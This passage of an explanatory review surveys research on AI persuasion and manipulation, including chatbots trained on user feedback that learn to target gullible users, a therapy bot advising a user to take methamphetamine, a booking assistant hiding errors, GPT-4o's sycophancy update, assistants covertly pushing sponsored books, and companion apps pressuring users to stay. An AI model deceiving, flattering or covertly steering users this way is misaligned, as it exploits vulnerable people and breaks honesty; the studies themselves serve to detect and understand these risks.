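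Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to treat the others appropriately. The researchers also compared how a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users replied to two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as too dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it warned him against a relapse and offered to help him look for alternatives.

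The researchers had asked this model to write out its reasoning before it replied. For the dependent version of the man, it wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like a plan to exploit him, but such written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. In most cases, the model justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

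### What the model used to tell users apart

A note calling a user gullible makes it easy to identify whom to target, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful.

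In another test, gameable users and the others opened with identical messages and had identical notes, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. An assistant without a memory feature could therefore still learn to target people, though with more mistakes.

Half of the users in these extra tests were gameable, so the tests do not show that a model could identify gameable users by their replies alone if they made up only 2% of users.

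### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when three quarters of the data were safety examples. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A developer who relied on those tests could conclude that the problem was solved.

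The tests were poor at detecting targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original model. The test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so the trained chatbot gives its normal answers.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every environment. In the booking environment, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this even though its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deception.

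### Why nobody has to intend it

Targeting can develop when the reward depends on how users react, something in the conversation hints at who will react in which way, and the model can change its behaviour in response to those hints. Suppose a phone company trains its assistant to make sales, and the assistant can add the sentence "this offer ends at midnight". Among customers who give in to deadlines, the sentence raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 50%. It annoys everyone else and lowers their chance from 20% to 15%. If p is the probability that a customer gives in to deadlines, the sentence increases sales when

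p × 30 > (1 − p) × 5

that is, when p is above 1/7, or about 14%.

If only 2% of customers give in to deadlines, mentioning a deadline to everyone would lose about four sales per 100 customers. But suppose 60% of the customers who give in ask how long the offer lasts, compared with 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a customer who asks has about a 20% probability of being the kind who gives in, so mentioning the deadline to anyone who asks would increase sales. Training the assistant to make sales would push it towards doing this, although about four in five of the customers it pressured would not be the kind who give in.

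The company would not need to store a profile of anyone. Someone could look up and correct one of Kaptein's persuasion profiles, but this model would contain only a tendency to write a certain sentence after a certain question, spread across its billions of numbers. A customer could delete every note in the assistant's memory without changing that tendency.

If a quarter of customers give in to deadlines, p is already above 14% before a customer writes anything. By the same calculation, an assistant that cannot tell customers apart would then sell the most by mentioning the deadline to all of them.

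### When the model cannot see who wants what

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, observed both outcomes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from zero to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

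When training did not reveal what each user wanted, the model became more lenient with everyone. Before training, it cleared 34% of the writers whom Reddit readers had found at fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in the training mix. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the rise averaged 11 points among writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 among those who made no request. The model could still distinguish guilty from innocent writers as well as before, but it cleared both more readily.

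When users' goals were stated during training, the model mostly targeted users by goal. It cleared at least 96% of writers who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault writers who had other goals. Unlike the favourite colours in the earlier study, a meaningless tag for each type of user did not lead to targeting. Zhang and colleagues tried the tags only once, so it is unclear which cues are enough to produce targeting.

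An assistant with a memory may be closer to the second case. Dash and colleagues found a note in ChatGPT's memory that a user relied heavily on its advice. That note is much like the descriptions that marked people as gameable in the therapy experiment.

### Do real users reward the same things?

All of these language-model experiments used simulated users, and some scenarios were artificial. For example, booking tools failed every time, and users who tried something dangerous reliably felt better for it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, but argue that their result matters if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

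User ratings suggest that some systems do learn by themselves to exploit the way people decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, as did those in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, probably because those users had not noticed. Users rated whole conversations, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred a more careful answer.

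Rather than training directly on such ratings, a company can use a source of reward like Anthropic's preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues used a preference model to select from up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of behaviour. This neither increased nor reduced the behaviour much, so the preference model was less of a risk than raw ratings but offered little protection.

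Other human judgements support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had compared AI answers. In votes from the website Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with the rest tied. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the figures were almost equal, at 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so people who preferred agreement were not always rewarding flattery.

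### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

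The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But it did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it largely for that reason. User approval had helped to make the model sycophantic, and it also made the update look like an improvement.

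The episode shows that user ratings can help push a widely used assistant in a harmful direction without anyone intending it. OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour, which is closer to the leniency that Zhang and colleagues found when goals were hidden than to targeting particular users. It does not report whether the model treated impulsive or dependent users differently.

### Do current models adapt their agreement to the user?

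Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on messages that called for correction or pushback. Placing a short description of an invented user who matched the message before it made the models wrongly agree 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user had little effect, so the models were reacting to the match between person and message rather than to the extra text.

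The models also responded to signs of how a user would take disagreement. Without any description, they wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Differences between the two groups' messages may explain part of this gap. The experiment also cannot show where this behavior came from, since a model could have learned it from human writing, in which people often avoid arguing with someone who won't listen.

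## Does fitting the message to the person make an AI more persuasive?

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models are more persuasive when they have information about the user. Some studies found a clear gain and others found almost none, partly because they compared the personalised AI with different baselines.

### Experiments that found a gain

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match readers' psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages influenced people significantly more than non-personalised ones. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) report in their survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, that tailored ads in this research sometimes raised the price people were willing to pay.

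In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies of political ads tailored to personality. Noels and colleagues report that participants judged the ads matching their personality to be more persuasive. However, people can judge an ad persuasive without changing their minds.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Each of 900 people had a ten-minute live debate with either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with sides assigned at random. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

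GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had this information. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were then 81% higher than in debates between two people without the information. This means that when the personalised GPT-4 and a human debater differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Seeing the same facts about their opponents did not measurably help human debaters.

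### Compared with what?

The 81% combines GPT-4's advantage over a human with the advantage of having personal information. Without that information, GPT-4 had 22% higher odds than a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the unrounded odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, isolates the effect of personalisation. The result is 1.49, so personal information raised GPT-4's own odds by an estimated 49%.

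The original article reported that difference as significant (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error and reports p = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the experiment is compatible with a large benefit or none. About 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. If the true gain in odds is 49%, a new experiment would need roughly 350 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

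How much personal information helps also depends on how persuasive the AI is without it. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so the version without personal information had little room to argue. Personal information might help less when a model can argue at length.

### Experiments that found little

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared political messages that GPT-4 wrote on the spot, with or without data about the reader. Both kinds changed people's views, but the difference in their effects was not statistically significant.

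Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with Teeny and Matz that their own study should not be read as proof that personalisation fails. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and they expected other methods to do better. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that neither messages customised to the reader nor messages that drew the reader into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

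The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK twice rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Between the two ratings, most of them talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, while a control group did not. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and shifted agreement by about 9.4 percentage points in the average condition.

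The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. In the simplest, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. In another, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts, such as age, party and political knowledge. In the third, they gave the same information to a second model that chose between possible replies.

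Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the AI had larger effects.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 pp |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 pp |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 pp |
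| Choosing the most promising replies of open models | 2.32 pp |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 pp |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |

Instructing models to use facts made them 27% more persuasive. Changes to post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, made them up to 51% more persuasive.

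The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation, because the generic models also read everything the participant wrote to them. If someone mentioned a sick parent while discussing hospitals, any of the models could respond to that. An assistant that already has a long chat with a user may similarly gain little from a profile of them.

An average can also hide a few large effects. If personalisation moved one person in fifty by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would still be 0.43 points. The experiments give no sign of such a pattern, but it would matter greatly to a seller who could identify those people. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out a group that made up one in fifty users.

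### Learning which reply will work

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model, a model trained to score answers, to choose between replies. They built it by training GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations and their results to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

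Choosing among possible replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

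A reward model does a similar job to Kaptein's persuasion profiles, but it learns from thousands of other people and applies the result to someone new, using the conversation so far. If a person has just complained about taxes, it may score a reply about taxes more highly. Some of its benefit could therefore come from personalisation, even without a profile of that person, but the experiments did not measure how much.

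### Information as a rival explanation

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, and the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best. Two of the others fitted the argument to the person. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

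The researchers then counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion.

More claims also meant more mistakes. When that version of GPT-4o had to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because telling another model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

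Extra claims explain only part of the reward model's success. With open models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. The rest must have come from other features of the replies, such as better arguments or a better fit with the conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of information more directly by limiting how much an AI could write. It first compared several AI models, instructed to use facts, with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics together, prepared for about eight hours each and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000 for the best performance. The AI still moved people 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

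Next, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They practised against the AI, looked at how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, the AI led them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it reply more slowly and briefly. Normally it replied almost at once and averaged 294 words. With the limits, it waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, much like a debater. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

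The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. This supports the view that the AI's advantage comes mainly from information, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

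The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation here either. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI, which made about 12 claims per conversation. The debaters made only four or five, based on the increase that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report.

Human persuaders often tried to adapt to the listener. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

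The same pattern appeared in a further experiment on charitable giving. An AI that explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve raised giving by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the effect on opinions faded, however. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

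### Could information replace a profile?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest one possible reason why making more claims persuades better: people become more likely to hear the argument that appeals to them. A persuader that makes 37 claims therefore does not need to know in advance which one will work.

Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of convincing a listener, independently of the others, and a good profile doubles that to 20%. With two claims, the profile raises the chance that at least one convinces the listener from 19% to 36%. With 37 claims, that chance is already 98% without a profile, so the profile can add at most 2 percentage points.

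If persuasion works like this, personalisation should help most in short messages. The results only partly fit this prediction. Matz and colleagues found gains with written messages, and GPT-4 was brief in the debates where it seemed to benefit from personal information. But Hackenburg and Margetts also used single messages and found no significant gain. Personalising both the limited and the unlimited AI in the debaters' experiment would test the prediction directly.

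Which approach makes sense for a company may depend on how much space it has. The phone company in the student's case might have only a one-line ad under ChatGPT's answer, so it would need to choose the right argument. An assistant that talks to the student for ten minutes can go through all the arguments.

### Personalised advertisements

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested four one-line ads for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote one for people high in openness (a personality trait associated with curiosity and new ideas) and one for people high in neuroticism, who worry more. Humans wrote the other two, one for each group. Each of the 400 participants rated one ad and later filled in a personality questionnaire.

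People high in openness rated the AI's ad aimed at open people 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other people, a statistically significant difference. The ad aimed at neurotic people did not work better on its target group. People high in neuroticism were less inclined than others to buy the phone after seeing it (3.77 compared with 4.15), though this difference could be due to chance. An ad that plays on someone's worries may put them off.

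This experiment is weak evidence for personalisation because it had no generic ad for comparison. It compared different people's reactions to the same text, and people high in openness may be more enthusiastic about new phones regardless of the ad.

In a second experiment, 800 people chose between an AI-made and a human-made ad, both of which relied on expert authority, popularity, rational argument or scarcity. They preferred the AI's ad 59.1% of the time, though it had no significant advantage with scarcity ("this offer ends at midnight"). Meguellati and colleagues describe a progression from matching humans at personalisation to beating them at persuasion. But the second experiment cannot show that general persuasion principles work better than a personal fit, because it used newer models, gave each ad its own picture and included no personalised ads.

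### Personalised investment advice

Personalisation had a much clearer effect in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three real drug companies, whose names were hidden, as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking, and ranked the companies again.

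For half of the participants, GPT-5.4 knew the person's values and had to connect every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, age, income or household. Separately, for half of the participants, it matched its writing style to their personality. In every condition, it had the same evidence about the companies and followed the same sequence of arguments.

Connecting the advice to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also moved people's rankings closer to the AI's, by an average of one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. Matching the writing style raised the share who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the difference was not significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

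The comparison was fairly demanding because the generic version of the AI also had each participant's first ranking and their reasons for it. But participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings shifted towards the AI's favourite by the same amount with or without personal details. Some people may have reordered companies they considered about equally good. In the drift-diffusion model, a small push has the most effect on such choices.

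The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, so it did not depend on the person's age or income. The AI might tell one 60-year-old that their age favoured Company A and tell another that it favoured Company C. Age and income can be good reasons to choose one investment over another, but here the personal details made an arbitrary recommendation more convincing without making it more suitable.

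Findings about political persuasion may also not apply well to such decisions. People often have settled political opinions, and their job or household may have little to do with the political question. An investor choosing between three unfamiliar companies is less likely to have a settled opinion, and Rahman and colleagues found signs that people with less investment experience were easier to influence.

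### Did the experiments test how people decide?

Most of these experiments gave the AI facts about who people were or what they thought, but few about how they made decisions.

| Experiment | What the AI could use | What this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Mainly who the person is |
| Salvi and colleagues | Five demographic facts and political affiliation | Who the person is |
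| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic data | Who the person is |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and nine further facts | Who the person is, what they think and how sure they are |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness or neuroticism | Who the person is |
| Rahman and colleagues | Background, values, personality, first ranking and reasons | Who the person is and what they want |

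Of the nine further facts in the table, how confident people were in their opinion comes closest to a decision pattern. An unsure person may hesitate and be easier to persuade. But the researchers combined confidence with everything else they knew about the person, so its separate effect is unclear. None of the AIs had a record of which messages had persuaded the person before, how far ahead the person planned or how steeply they discounted later drawbacks.

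Reviews of the research cannot yet fill this gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, with an estimate of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour. Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debates, used personalisation. The paper's search for studies ended in May 2025, before the largest experiments appeared.

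To test properly whether tailoring works, researchers could first record how a few hundred people's choices respond to deadlines, popularity and delayed costs, then have an AI try to sell each person something. The AI would receive the person's own record in one group, a stranger's record in another, and no record in a third. It would have the same facts and use the same number of words in every group, and the researchers would count the purchases in each.

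The group with a stranger's record is needed because even a wrong description can make a model more persuasive, as it did in Han and colleagues' simulations. Kaptein's trials of persuasion profiles did use people's own responses, but they relied on a small set of fixed messages rather than an AI that could write new ones.

### Heart rate and pupil size

A system could also track how someone reacts while they are making up their mind. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tried this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest exchange. Participants did not learn until after the second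 conversation that the chatbot could use such data.

With the data, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale. They moved towards it in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without. Since the scale spans six points, 0.57 equals about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about twenty times the gain from personalisation in the largest political experiments. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, or roughly 1 to 18 points out of 100. The participants came from university channels, and they discussed a different topic each time, which could also have affected the results.

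A more basic problem is that when Wei and colleagues removed the data, they also removed the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply. The replies were also less likely to contain a question when the chatbot had the data and instructions (68% on average, compared with 92% when it had neither). People may have responded to a more assertive chatbot rather than to one that understood them better.

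A pretest offers some evidence that the data affected the chatbot's responses. Judges saw signs that the chatbot adapted to emotion in almost every case when it had both data and instructions, but in only 15% of cases when it had the instructions alone. The pretest did not check whether the chatbot interpreted the data correctly, and a racing heart can mean doubt, anger or excitement about the headset. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the same instructions and another person's heart rate, its success would have little to do with inferring the user's emotions.

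## Can an assistant steer a choice without the user noticing?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people can tell which side the AI is arguing for. But a shopping assistant seems neutral even if a seller has paid for the recommendation. Researchers have tested hidden steering in book choices, everyday advice, goodbyes to companion apps and opinions about an economic policy. The effects range from very large to barely measurable.

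### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, reports the largest effect. In early 2026, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book, but because of logistical problems they later got its price in cash. The software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it showed, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

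One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups chatted with an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Group | What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
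| Chat, persuasion | Tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Did the same, under instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

For the detection score, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. A person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no favouring.

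Showing sponsored books first made little difference in search or chat. The big increase came when the researchers told the assistant to persuade, and it was similar for all five models. OpenAI says the ads now in ChatGPT do not influence the answers. As long as OpenAI keeps the ads and answers separate, these ads are closer to the placement group.

### How many people did it steer unnoticed?

In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported any bias, yet persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with placement alone. Even if everyone who noticed the bias was steered by it, the assistant must have steered at least 12 people in every 100 without their noticing. The real number is probably higher, and would be about 27 in 100 if the people it steered noticed the bias as often as everyone else.

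When the assistant hid its aim, fewer people reported any bias (14.6%), but its effect was also smaller, at 13.8 points more than placement. By the same calculation, it steered about 12 in 100 people unnoticed, probably fewer than the version that made no effort to hide. A company would therefore have reason to choose the hidden version only if it cared more about avoiding discovery than about sales.

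People had trouble noticing that the assistant was promoting books, but those who suspected something were usually right about which ones. On average, sponsored books made up 80% of those they named in the persuasion group and 68% in the hidden group.

### Do "Sponsored" labels help?

The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, runs from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. Labels may help somewhat, but the share remained far above the placement group's 26.8%. The groups with labels and with hidden persuasion also took part in a second study, about two weeks after the first, which slightly weakens comparisons with the other three groups.

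People shown sponsorship labels had a detection score of only 35.1%. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the assistant described the books. Readers can skip a labeled ad on a search page, but a label on one book in a chat doesn't show them that the assistant has talked down the other four. Some of the assistants presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

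### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers see this as a sign that the assistant had created real interest, since people it had merely pushed into a choice would have taken the money.

They then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 in the placement group and about 5 in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one with labels. The drop in the persuasion groups equals roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book. Most people kept their original choice even after learning how the assistant had influenced it.

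But about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone chose $2 over a book. If a book was worth less than $2 to them, the difference between two books was worth even less. In the drift-diffusion model, a small push has the most effect on people who are nearly indifferent, and many of these participants probably were. A student about to spend €1,080 on a phone contract has more reason to check the alternatives.

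### Faint praise and personal tailoring

In the persuasion group, the assistant also described sponsored books more favourably than the others. It used glowing language for them 96 percentage points more often and linked them to the user's tastes 65 points more often. It added caveats to the non-sponsored books 55 points more often and gave them dull descriptions 42 points more often. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare.

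Talking down the alternatives was most strongly linked to success. People were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant added caveats only to the unsponsored ones than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions and 11.8 for personal tailoring. If the link with tailoring is causal, tailoring accounts for about 8 (0.65 × 11.8) of the 34 points that persuasion added. It may not be causal, because the assistant adapted its tactics to the conversation. A user who talks at length about favourite novels gives the assistant more to work with, and may also be more open to suggestions.

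Tailoring here means using tastes people had mentioned in the chat. The assistant had no stored profile and no information about how these people made decisions, so the experiment tests steering within a conversation and cannot show what a decision profile would add. The researchers expect that an advertiser who also matched the sponsored products to the user could be even more effective.

### Ads based on a user's chats

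*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes a chatbot that uses a language model to profile users from their current and earlier chats, pick a product and work an ad for it into the answer. Its developers compared how people rated answers with and without ads on qualities such as credibility and neutrality.

Tang and Shin (2026), two of the developers, later reported in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. Such statements are a poor measure of hidden influence because people cannot report an influence they never noticed, and some may credit the AI with a decision they would have made anyway. The keep-or-cash test avoids this problem by recording what people do.

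### Hidden goals in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a profile makes hidden steering stronger. In the study, known as PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each chose an everyday question about money, health, privacy, work or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated how strongly they believed a related statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

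In four of the six groups, GPT-4o had a hidden goal. The goal could be harmful, such as making the user spend more or depend on the AI, or prosocial, such as steering them towards cheaper options or support from other people. At each turn, the software offered the model three tactics, such as guilt, flattery or scarcity, and the model could use one or none. In half of the groups, the model also received a profile of the user's income, personality, moral values and life goals, along with their first rating of the statement.

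| Hidden goal | Average change without a profile | Average change with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 points towards the goal | 10.38 points towards the goal |
| Prosocial | 2.77 points away from the goal | 0.36 points away from the goal |

In the two groups without a hidden goal, beliefs changed by an average of 3.45 points without a profile and −0.50 with one.

Profiles had no significant effect (p = 0.35). For harmful goals, the estimated gain was 0.68 points (95% confidence interval about −4 to 5), so the study was too small to detect the gain of less than half a point that personalisation produced in the largest political experiments. The profiles also mostly described who people were and what they valued, rather than how they responded to guilt or scarcity.

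Shen and colleagues warn that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. They also suggest that the gap between harmful and prosocial goals may have arisen simply because many people already agreed with the prosocial statements. Someone whose agreement starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, so the result does not show that harmful advice is inherently more convincing.

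Sabour and colleagues had tested hidden objectives a year earlier, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Shen and colleagues report that participants moved towards harmful options in both financial and emotional decisions. An AI with only a hidden objective influenced them nearly as much as one that also used explicit psychological strategies. A company that wanted to steer its users might therefore not need to give the model such strategies, because a capable model can find its own.

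### Pressure at the moment of leaving

The experiments with books and advice used assistants that researchers had told to steer people. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, provide evidence from products already in use. Their makers often earn more when users stay longer, and many users say goodbye before leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets.

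Researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanges four messages with a companion and then says goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that pressed the user to stay. In some, the companion said it was too early to go, hinted at something the user would miss or claimed that it would suffer. In others, it demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or role-played holding the user back.

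Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The often-quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish; the average with it included is 31%.

These figures do not show that the companies planned the behaviour. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model could learn clingy replies from romantic fiction. But the replies came after only four exchanges with a new simulated user, so the apps did not need much information about a user to produce them.

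De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 people sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. On average, people who received a friendly farewell sent another 0.23 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, people sent another 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four replies also kept people longer than the friendly farewell did, but by less.

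People stayed out of curiosity or to object, and they did not expect to enjoy the chat more. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a companion that had "grabbed" them by the arm. In another experiment, the hint about one more thing worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of chat.

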